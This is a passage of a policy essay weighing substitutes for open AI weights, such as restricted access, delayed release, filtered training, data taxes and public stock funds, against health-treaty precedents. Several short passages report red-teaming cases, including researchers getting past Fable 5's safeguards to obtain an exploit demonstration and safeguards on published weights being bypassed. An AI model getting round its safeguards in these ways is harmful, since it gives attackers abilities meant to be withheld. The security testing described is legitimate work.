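AI models are also harder to handle than the papers were. Without their methods, the papers would still have warned health officials that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, but a summary of a model's abilities is much less useful to someone who wanted to run the model. Misusing the papers also required a laboratory and a lot of training, while people worry about AI models partly because they may reduce the training an attacker needs.

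### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

The agreement Fukuda wanted to protect began with a complaint much like the reciprocity claim. Late in 2006, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO. Fidler (2008) explains in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia provided. Developing countries gave their viruses away, and companies in rich countries used them and patented products the developing countries couldn't afford.

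Indonesia could withhold its next virus sample, which gave it bargaining power that people who post on the web lack. But its protest also put other people at risk. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* calls the refusal, which lasted for most of 2007, "potentially dangerous" because health officials needed the samples to track the virus.

In May 2011 the WHO's 194 member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2024) explains how it works. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic with a network of laboratories. Manufacturers that use the network pay a total of $28 million a year, most of which helps countries with weak health systems prepare. Companies that receive virus materials also sign binding contracts, in which vaccine and antiviral makers promise the WHO a fixed percentage of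 their output in the next flu pandemic. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* notes that a 2019 amendment requires some companies that use the materials only indirectly to sign too.

By December 2025, the WHO had collected $350 million and signed more than 100 contracts securing about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. That is much better than the vague appeals to goodwill Creative Commons started with. But no flu pandemic has tested the contracts yet, and 11% would leave most of the vaccine to other buyers.

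The framework's benefits go largely to countries that would otherwise lack them. Countries that share viruses don't get the manufacturers' factories, and they don't have to prove which of their samples led to which vaccine. The framework is a good precedent for settling a debt to a large group with something other than what the debtor built. But companies weren't withholding vaccines for fear of misuse, so it is a poor precedent for withholding something because it is dangerous.

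Countries have found it hard to extend the idea beyond flu. They adopted a broader WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, which they still haven't finished. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to complete it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing proposals from the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include binding contracts, but negotiators disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to build on.

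When the talks opened in September, nearly all the regional groups that spoke raised contracts, and developing countries insisted on binding ones (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). Even the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential was still undecided (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, the member states repeated that they aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

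Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks the negotiators are relying on the wrong kind of pressure, because a company can often get a pathogen from another source and it may be impossible to prove which sample or genetic sequence it used. Love suggests that governments require manufacturers to share benefits when authorising or buying their products, because manufacturers need governments' cooperation at that point.

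This problem is worse for AI, because developers have already copied the data and nobody can trace most answers to a source. A government could follow Love's advice and attach a duty to the sale of AI models. Unless the government gave a discount to companies that had licensed all their data, the duty would apply to them too, which would make it closer to a tax on the industry than to repayment of a debt.

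### Five tests for a substitute

A substitute should come as close as possible to what open weights would have given people, without the danger that justified withholding them. The two precedents suggest five questions to ask about any proposal:

| Test | Secure access to the H5N1 methods, as planned | WHO influenza framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the same people? | Only those with an approved need | Countries, especially those with poor access to vaccines |
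| Does it give the same good? | Yes, for those approved | Mostly finished products and money |
| Does it match the benefit taken? | The plan set no amount | Partly, through annual payments and shares of production |
| Does it resist withdrawal? | No, if the government could end access | Largely, because the contracts are binding |
| Does it avoid the danger? | Partly, since fewer people would see the methods | Yes, a vaccine is a poor weapon |

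A company can't settle a debt to the public by giving a large sum to its local opera house. Open weights are available to everyone, at least in principle, so a substitute that reaches only selected universities gives most people nothing. It might still be a reasonable part of a larger return.

Open weights let people use, study and modify a model independently of its developer. A free chatbot account lets them use the model but gives them very little ability to study or modify it. That may be enough for a teacher, but a laboratory that wants to retrain the model on its own data would get almost nothing from the account.

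In the cabin and dock cases, the amount owed depends on the owner's loss. The shipowner paid $500 for damage to the dock, not the value of the ship it had saved. A debt of reciprocity depends instead on the benefit received, which seems the better measure for AI. If the debt depended on loss, a small laboratory that built a brilliant model from very little public text might owe an enormous sum because the public would have valued the weights highly. Nobody can calculate the benefit exactly, but the WHO framework shows that negotiators can agree on payments and percentages without doing so.

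A substitute that the developer can cancel next year is worth much less than a permanent download, especially to a hospital or school that depends on it. A binding contract or an independent fund would be more secure than a promise, which is why developing countries are pushing hard for contracts in Geneva. But if the substitute is access to a dangerous model, the developer may need some power to withdraw it. It must be able to cut off a customer who asks how to spread a virus. A rule could still prevent it from cutting off everyone to raise its profits.

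The danger test differs from the other four because a substitute has to pass it. If the substitute is as dangerous as open weights, the developer has no reason to prefer it. The substitute should remove most of the danger that justified withholding the weights, but it doesn't have to be perfectly safe, since even a closed model carries some risk.

For a really dangerous model, no substitute for open weights can do well on every test, because the freedom to modify a model and run it privately accounts for much of both the value and the danger of open weights. A company could offer more money or wider access in compensation, but people who wanted the weights so they wouldn't have to rely on the company may reasonably think they have lost something money can't replace.

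## Structured, delayed and partial access

The substitutes closest to open weights give people some use of the model itself. A developer can keep the weights private and choose who uses the model, publish the weights after a delay, or publish a version that lacks some dangerous abilities. These options differ a lot in what the public gets and how much danger remains.

### From a chat window to a copy of the weights

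*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a way for developers to let people use AI software without handing it over. The developer has to limit what people can do with the system and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services suited this best because they give the developer more control than software on the user's own hardware. The idea depends on treating AI software as a tool as well as information, since a company can let people use a model without revealing its weights.

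Most people can use a model only through the developer's service, with its filters in place. Vetted security teams and biologists can use versions with fewer filters. Some researchers and auditors need to retrain a model or look inside it, so a developer might offer them an interface with wider permissions. It might also allow a gated download, which gives an approved recipient a copy of the weights. That goes beyond structured access because the weights leave the developer, and a single leak would turn the gated download into an open release.

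Ordinary access to a model as a service is a poor way to give something back to the public, because developers mostly sell that access. It counts as giving something back only if the company provides more than it would have sold anyway, for example by letting schools use the model free or by giving researchers permissions that bring in no revenue.

### What other methods can replace

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They considered three reasons people want open release (outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI) and asked how far other methods could serve the same aims.

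Outside evaluation is the easiest benefit to provide without open weights. Auditors can find many problems by sending prompts and reading the answers, and those who need to fine-tune the model can do it through a research interface. Developers can also invite the public to look for faults. An early OpenAI contest for ChatGPT offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 1,500 submissions, though the company found few problems that its own testers had missed. The main weakness is that the developer usually picks the auditors and may pick friendly ones. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to consider compulsory audits.

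The progress that open weights allow is harder to achieve through restricted access. Open weights help most with new applications, because anyone can adapt the model to a use its developer never thought of. Developers could approve outsiders' plug-ins instead, but outsiders would then need permission. Safety researchers can often test a model's behaviour through an interface, but they need nearly full access to study its internal workings. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought the methods for studying internal workings were too immature for the largest models, so publishing those models would have added little. That judgement may no longer hold.

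They also describe a problem they call "independence by permissions". A researcher may be free to publish anything but able to investigate only what the company's settings allow. Researchers may not even know which permissions to request, because the company has little reason to reveal what it suspects about its own model. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests should decide who gets access. This would be fairer than letting the company decide, but researchers would still have to apply, which they wouldn't need to do if they could download the weights.

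The third aim is public control over AI, and they think people expect too much of open weights in achieving it. Publishing a model lets more people build on it, but gives the public little say in what companies build next or how governments regulate AI. To give the public more say, they recommend public deliberation and regulation.

They also point out that people can benefit from a model they never use. A supervised laboratory could run a drug-discovery system that might otherwise be used to design poisons, and everyone could have the resulting medicines. This is a good answer to the claim that restricted access gives the public nothing, but a weaker one for a hospital that wants to stop depending on the developer, since patients who take the medicines gain no control over the model.

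### Who got Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are an example of restricted access. In April 2026 Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

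In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet its security requirements, and that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

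If a company can admit only 200 organisations, it makes sense to start with those whose failure would hurt the most people. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so it had admitted at most about one in a thousand of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying for access. It also describes a similar system at OpenAI, which vets defenders before giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. A security firm that either company turns away may lose customers to a rival that got in.

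Access widened on 9 June, when Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to approved defenders, while the general public got Fable 5, which passes risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. A virologist may lose a great deal by using Fable, but most users, such as historians and accountants, lose almost nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the current public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, compared with 75.3% for the restricted one.

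Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and life scientists have their own verification programme. The price has fallen by about two-thirds, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A security review in which the model read 50 million tokens and wrote 5 million would have cost $1,875 at the original rates and costs $600 now. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse, whereas a hospital that runs a model privately hopes to keep its data to itself.

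Restricted access benefits the wider public indirectly. The repairs that Mozilla made to Firefox while testing Mythos Preview protect anyone who updates the browser. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. These are real returns to the public, but nobody has tied their size to what Anthropic gained from public material, and usage credits presumably cost the company less than their face value. Axios also notes that selective access lets the companies make money from abilities they consider too dangerous for general sale, so the programme would make commercial sense even if they owed the public nothing.

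### The order of June 2026

One of the five tests for a substitute is whether anyone can take it away. The US government showed how easily it could do so on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when its order on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

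*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but if it is correct, the government cut off a very large number of people to block something other models could already do.

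Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

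The dispute also led to deeper access for government auditors. Anthropic promised to let government testers examine important new models and their safeguards before release, with help from its staff. At the government's request, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the resulting oversight system as ad hoc.

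A company that promises the public permanent access to a model can't guarantee that its government will allow it. People of many nationalities wrote the training data. If that government limits this substitute for open weights to its own citizens, a Kenyan programmer who contributed to the data may get nothing.

The government does need some power of this kind, because access offered in place of open weights must also avoid the danger that justified withholding them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could require officials to give their evidence, set an end date for any block, and exempt users whose work is plainly harmless. It would make structured access more dependable, though still much less dependable than having the weights on one's own computer.

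### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it briefly held back the weights because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's admission that these abilities had grown faster than expected. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Other people could already pay to use it as a service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month, and the security review that costs $600 with Mythos 5.2 would cost $92 at GLM-5.3's rates.

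Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that the licence permits modification and commercial use. It requires a security review only for organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and offer the model to others as a service. That requirement might make a large cloud company more careful, but it wouldn't apply to a criminal running a private copy.

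The public waited only two weeks for GLM-5.3 and got nearly everything that an immediate release would have given it. Anyone with the hardware can keep the model, study it and retrain it.

The delay did much less to reduce the danger. It lasted two weeks, which by Anthropic's count is about the average time it takes to fix a serious flaw, and only the selected partners had special access during that time. Z.ai used the period mainly to improve safeguards, which users can remove from published weights. It acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model, and Anthropic later bypassed the safeguards with simple techniques.

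Seger and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. They recommend releasing models in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use each version before releasing the next. If the developer has to add many safeguards along the way, they take that as a strong sign that people would misuse the open weights. By that standard, Z.ai's need for two weeks of extra safety work was a reason to consider a longer delay. A test period is of little use if the developer has already decided to publish at the end of it.

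A delay of several months could do more good, as long as defenders have the model and the money to make repairs. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The public would get an older model and the developer might lose customers to rivals that didn't wait, but both drawbacks seem acceptable if the repairs prevent a serious attack.

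### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, K3, had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement it would have made without filtering.

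A likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. A model that can follow a large program and fix its bugs has learned much of what it needs to attack one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that attackers and defenders share. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so removing material from the later training data couldn't erase what K3 had already learned. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and Casper and colleagues say it is hard to remove afterwards.

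Filtering looks more promising for biology. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which developers greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons by filtering its pretraining data, although one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss failed. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole technical field, and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents.

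Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model protects open weights better than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to make it answer. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough data and patience can still do this, so the aim is to make it difficult.

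A filtered model comes closest of these substitutes to giving back to the public in kind. The retired teacher who wrote about beetles can download it, keep it and change it, and probably won't miss what Moonshot left out. Specialists lose the most, such as defenders who need to understand attacks or scientists who work on dangerous viruses, but they could apply for supervised access to an unfiltered version.

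Delay therefore makes more sense than filtering for hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair software and need the same skills as attackers. Filtering makes more sense for biology, where extra months bring less protection and few legitimate users need the removed material.

### Release tied to tests

A developer could choose among these options based on how dangerous each model proves to be. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of access in which the developer opens a model only as far as the evidence of safety allows. They point out that, at present, one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after hardly any testing. If all developers followed the same rules, the birdsong model could be public on its first day. A strong hacking model might go to defenders for some months before its weights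 were released, and a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus would stay with vetted laboratories.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence of safety. No test can show that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for a model, so a regulator that demanded proof would never approve the release of a capable model. A vague standard would let companies publish or withhold whatever suited them. It would be better to name the dangerous abilities and set thresholds for them before testing begins, and to have outsiders test versions of the model that they have tried to make more dangerous.

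Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, could help set the thresholds. Two of its four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond tools already available and how many kinds of attack it assists. A tester could apply both to an open model. A third criterion, how hard the jailbreak is to discover, matters less for open models because people who hold the weights can retrain the model.

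Compulsory tests might also favour large companies. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that the tests would cost Anthropic little, since it already does such work, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. This objection is reasonable if developers must pay for the tests, but much weaker if public bodies like CAISI and AISI run them at no charge and concentrate on the few most capable models.

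Here is how the four approaches do on the five tests for a substitute:

| Test | Restricted Mythos access | GLM-5.3's delay | Kimi K3.1 Pro's filtered training | Release tied to tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the same people? | No, only vetted organisations | Yes, two weeks later | Yes | Only for models that pass |
| Does it give the same good? | Use of the model, without the weights | Yes | Yes, with less hacking ability | Only for models that pass |
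| Does it match the benefit taken? | No set amount | Gives the whole model | Gives most of the model's abilities | Varies with the test result |
| Does it resist withdrawal? | No | Yes, after release | Yes, after release | Only after release |
| Does it avoid the danger? | Largely | Very little | Partly | As well as the tests predict it |

Whatever its other merits, a substitute for withholding a model's weights has to address the danger that would justify withholding them. If GLM-5.3 was that dangerous, a two-week delay was not enough. If it wasn't, Z.ai was right to publish the weights, and the delay was a sensible precaution.

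### A promise to publish later

A company might promise to publish a model's weights once other developers have released comparable ones. This seems to meet both sides' main demands, because the public would eventually get the model itself, and the release would add little danger if attackers could already download something similar. It also fits the presumptive duty, since the developer would have to release the weights once its reason for withholding them no longer applied.

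The promise would have to cover each dangerous ability separately. By the end of September 2026, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's own tests. Under a promise based on hacking alone, Anthropic might have owed the public Mythos Preview's weights. But the company also restricts its Mythos models because of their abilities in biology, which GLM-5.3's hacking scores don't measure. An outside tester would need to find that the open models were comparable in every ability that had justified the restriction.

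If every leading developer made the same promise, they might all wait for one another and publish nothing. A fixed review date, perhaps two years after launch, would prevent this by requiring each developer to publish the weights or show that they were still dangerous. Conversely, one reckless developer could trigger releases by all the others. The first release would do most of the damage, but several models are harder to contain than one, and some might help an attacker where the first had failed. For abilities that could start a pandemic, another company's reckless release shouldn't be enough to trigger publication.

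The promise also adds little for the public, because it takes effect when people can already download a comparable model. That limits the extra benefit in much the same way as the extra danger. Researchers would still get another model to study, and customers would get another supplier. The release would be worth more to someone who thinks developers owe the public this particular model, or who worries that the existing open models have restrictive licences.

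Companies may object to the cost. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, only 64 days after a closed model had reached the same overall score. If the closed model's developer had promised to release its weights once an open model matched that score, it would have had about two months of exclusive sales, which might not have paid for the training. A guaranteed minimum period of exclusivity, such as a year, would make the promise more affordable without changing what the public finally receives.

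Keller would probably reject such a long wait, and people who worry about the total danger from many open models would still oppose the eventual release. But the promise should appeal to anyone who accepts a presumptive duty to publish and judges each release by the danger it adds. To make the promise binding, the company could deposit the weights with an independent trustee, who would publish them when the testers agreed the conditions had been met. The trustee would need security as good as the company's own, because anyone who stole that copy could release the model early.

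## Data dividends and public ownership

Developers could also repay the public in money, or in shares that come with a vote on what the company does. Money can reach people who will never run a model, and it suits an illustrator who wants no model at all. Unlike releasing open weights, paying people doesn't give anyone a model they could use to attack a hospital. The difficulty is getting companies to pay, and the main proposals differ most in how they would do that.

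### From a data dividend to a public data trust

In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "data dividend" that would give residents a share of the wealth companies make from their data. He left open who would pay and how the state would divide the money. The computer scientist Nick Vincent and three colleagues took up these questions the same year, mapping possible designs and simulating their results. In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, Vincent (2026) looks back on that work and on a 2021 report that followed it.

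The 2021 report advised against paying people individually for their data. Nobody can measure what one person's posts add to a model, and equal shares would be tiny. If a fund divided $10 billion among eight billion people, each would get $1.25, minus the cost of sending it. As a first step, the report suggested taxing companies on their dependence on data and spending the money on public goods, with a company's number of users as a rough measure of that dependence. This measure makes sense for a social network, whose data comes from its users, but an AI developer can train on much of the web before it has any users.

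In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national public trust that would crawl the web and license the data to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The money would go to funds that support the commons, such as grants to artists. They cite a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that goes to the country's artists. Because the trust would take a share of revenue, its income would grow as models replaced more human work.

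The trust could also attach conditions to its licence. Chan and colleagues suggest audits and structured access, partly to limit the amount of poor machine-written text. A developer that accepted those terms might have to keep its weights private, so a public that bargained through the trust could end up demanding the opposite of what Keller wanted.

Developers can bypass the trust by crawling the web themselves, which is the proposal's weak point. Chan and colleagues think a ban on crawling is infeasible and would harm researchers and archives, so they rely on incentives, possible regulation and technical checks. In one check, the trust would hide pairs of phrases in its data, and a model trained on that data would respond to the first phrase of a pair with the second. But a developer that also trained on data it had crawled itself could still pass. The trust would therefore ask for snapshots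 of the weights taken during training, and rerun parts of the training to confirm that its data alone had produced them. This would be expensive, and no version of the method had a proof that cheating was impossible.

Chan and colleagues also warned that the trust would lose bargaining power as developers relied more on synthetic data. Where the law lets developers train on public pages without permission, they would be paying the trust mainly for convenience.

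### Vincent's tax

In June 2026 Vincent proposed a tax that would work even if nobody controlled the data. It presumes that a highly capable model that makes money owes much of its ability to shared data, and leaves the company to show otherwise. The process has six steps:

1. Auditors measure the model's capabilities, which set a default tax rate.
2. The company lists its training data and labels each source by how it obtained it, for example under licence or by producing it internally.
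3. It supplies evidence for the labels, such as contracts.
4. It shows how much it used each source and at what stage of training.
5. It runs experiments to find out what each source contributed, for example by training a version of the model without it.
6. Auditors judge how much of the data's contribution the company has accounted for, and the tax authority lowers the tax to match.

Vincent gives an example of a model that earns $10 billion a year in rents, meaning profits above an ordinary return on investment. The law presumes that half of this came from the commons, so the company pays tax on $5 billion. If the company can show that half of the data's contribution came from licensed, governed or reciprocal sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent doesn't propose a tax rate for this example, but at 20% the company's bill would fall from $1 billion to $500 million.

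The presumption is a sensible response to the difficulty of working out how much of a model's value the public supplied. If the public had to prove its share, it would probably get nothing, because the company holds the records. The presumption would give the company a reason to run the experiments and share the results. Those results won't settle the question, since removing any one source may barely affect a model even if it depends on most of them.

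But a model's capability is a doubtful measure of how much it depends on shared data. Moonshot's extra training of Kimi K3, for example, would have raised the default tax even if the company had used no more public material. Vincent answers that reinforcement learning and synthetic data still depend heavily on human data, but accepts that the presumption might eventually stop being true.

Companies would also try to avoid the tax. One might buy a licence from its own subsidiary, or train on another model's answers and call them internal data. Vincent would scrutinise licences between related companies and apply a model's obligations to any synthetic data it produces. He thinks the plan fails completely if companies capture the auditors.

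A company can avoid the tax by licensing all its data and proving that this data produced the model's abilities. That would be good if the money reached the people who made the data. But a forum's owner can sell posts that its users wrote for free, so the tax will help pay those users only if the fair data markets that Vincent hopes it will encourage develop.

### Half of the stock

A tax on rents collects nothing from a company that makes a loss. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Senator Sanders would avoid this problem by taking shares, which can be valuable long before a company makes a profit.

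In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies took the creative work of millions of people without permission or payment, and that the wealth it generates must benefit humanity. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. According to its official summary, the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts. They would have 90 days to hand over the shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business, so that the public owned half of only the AI part.

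The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Seven commissioners would manage it and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to an AI safety expert and another to a labour representative. Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board, but the bill's summary mentions only the voting shares.

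Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5%, or $350 billion, a year. That is about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, so his figure of $1,000 is right. But these payments would use nearly all of the annual payout, leaving very little at first for the health care, education and housing that the bill also promises.

The estimate also shows how far the bill extends beyond companies that train models. If half of the stock is worth $7 trillion, half of Anthropic, at its May valuation of $965 billion, would supply about 7% of the fund. Much of the rest would have to come from other kinds of company, and the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A company that only rents out data centres hasn't trained on anyone's novels. Its profit from the demand for AI is more like a café's profit from the theatre next door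 than like what Jones takes with the bucket.

The fund would also have trouble paying out money while keeping control. If the companies paid no dividends, it would have to sell 5% of its shares every year to raise the cash. After ten years, its stake in each company would have fallen from 50% to about 30%, regardless of the share price. It could keep its votes by waiting for the companies to pay dividends, but that would delay Americans' $1,000.

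Sanders told reporters that the public couldn't lose money because the government would get the stock without buying it. That is true of the Treasury, but existing shareholders, including ordinary savers, would lose half their stake. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some of the biggest public pension plans stand to gain from the AI boom long before any public-stake proposal takes effect. A retired teacher might get $1,000 from the new fund while her pension fund lost some of its investments.

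Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors. Munis thought it was unlikely to become law, and it has not passed. However, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund.

### What the companies would give

Sanders points out that AI companies have proposed something similar. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic suggested national funds "with stakes in AI". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wants the federal government to send people cheques large enough to provide a "universal high income". In the passages Sanders quotes, the companies accept the general idea but do not say they would give up any particular share of their own stock.

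OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have equity, but couldn't support 50%. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Altman had floated 5% from each leading company. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the fund would start with $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that would give each American about $100. If only the leading model developers took part, both amounts would be much smaller.

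The companies may have other reasons to want the government as a shareholder. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. Abdullahi (2026) raises the problem of a government regulating companies it partly owns in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

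That conflict of interest matters for open weights in particular. If the Trump administration had owned shares in the leading closed developers when it was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, the ban would have protected the value of those shares, and people would have had more reason to doubt any claim that it was about security. A 5% stake might be especially bad, because it would give the government a financial interest in the companies but few votes to restrain them. With a 50% stake, the government could block a reckless decision, though it would also have far more money at risk if it did.

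Public ownership wouldn't settle whether to publish the weights either. Sanders's commissioners would have to keep the fund solvent and promote public safety and fair competition. Those aims could conflict if a model were safe to publish but earned a lot as a closed product.

### The Cali Fund

A United Nations fund has already tried to charge companies for using shared data. Scientists post the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free public databases, and companies use them to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. In 2024, countries that belong to the UN biodiversity convention met in Cali, Colombia, and agreed that these companies should help pay to protect nature and the communities that look after it. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 to collect the money.

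Under the Cali Fund, companies in the relevant industries should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $50 million a year at the revenue rate. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading* describes a proposal to ask only larger companies to pay, such as those with at least $50 million in revenue and $5 million in profits. A preparatory document mentioned raising $1 billion a year.

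By 20 October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The first was TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI. It explained in a letter that it was too small for the scheme to apply but was giving $1,000 anyway (TierraViva AI, 2025). The Cali Fund's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records this as the only contribution that year. After $7 of interest and $10 of fees, the fund ended 2025 with $997.

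Payment is voluntary, and an adviser at one environmental charity told AFP that no country had passed or was even discussing a law to encourage it. A company that pays has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Companies also want to know how the fund would spend their money, and fear that a country might charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's international federation says that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data to discover medicines.

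These problems came up again at the convention's October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* included the question of whether companies should pay on total revenue or could choose to pay only on products that use the data. AI companies would surely raise the same question. If a search engine adds AI answers, for instance, it is hard to say how much of its advertising revenue depends on them.

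Deciding who should receive the money has been less of an obstacle. CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the conference president's draft decision, would give half of any early payments to Indigenous peoples and local communities. The other half would go to governments, mostly of developing countries, under a formula based mainly on each country's biodiversity. Nobody would have to trace a product to a particular species. But the draft allowed early payments only once the fund had $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had collected. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts at the conference, though the fund was still nearly empty.

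The WHO's flu framework has raised far more than the Cali Fund, probably because its laboratories can ask for something in return for virus samples that manufacturers want. The genetic databases are open to everyone, including companies that never pay, and so is most of the web. The Cali Fund is therefore strong evidence against a voluntary data dividend, and fits what Creative Commons learned from its own appeals to goodwill. It is only weak evidence against a compulsory levy, because no government has made companies pay.

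### Investment and the rest of the world

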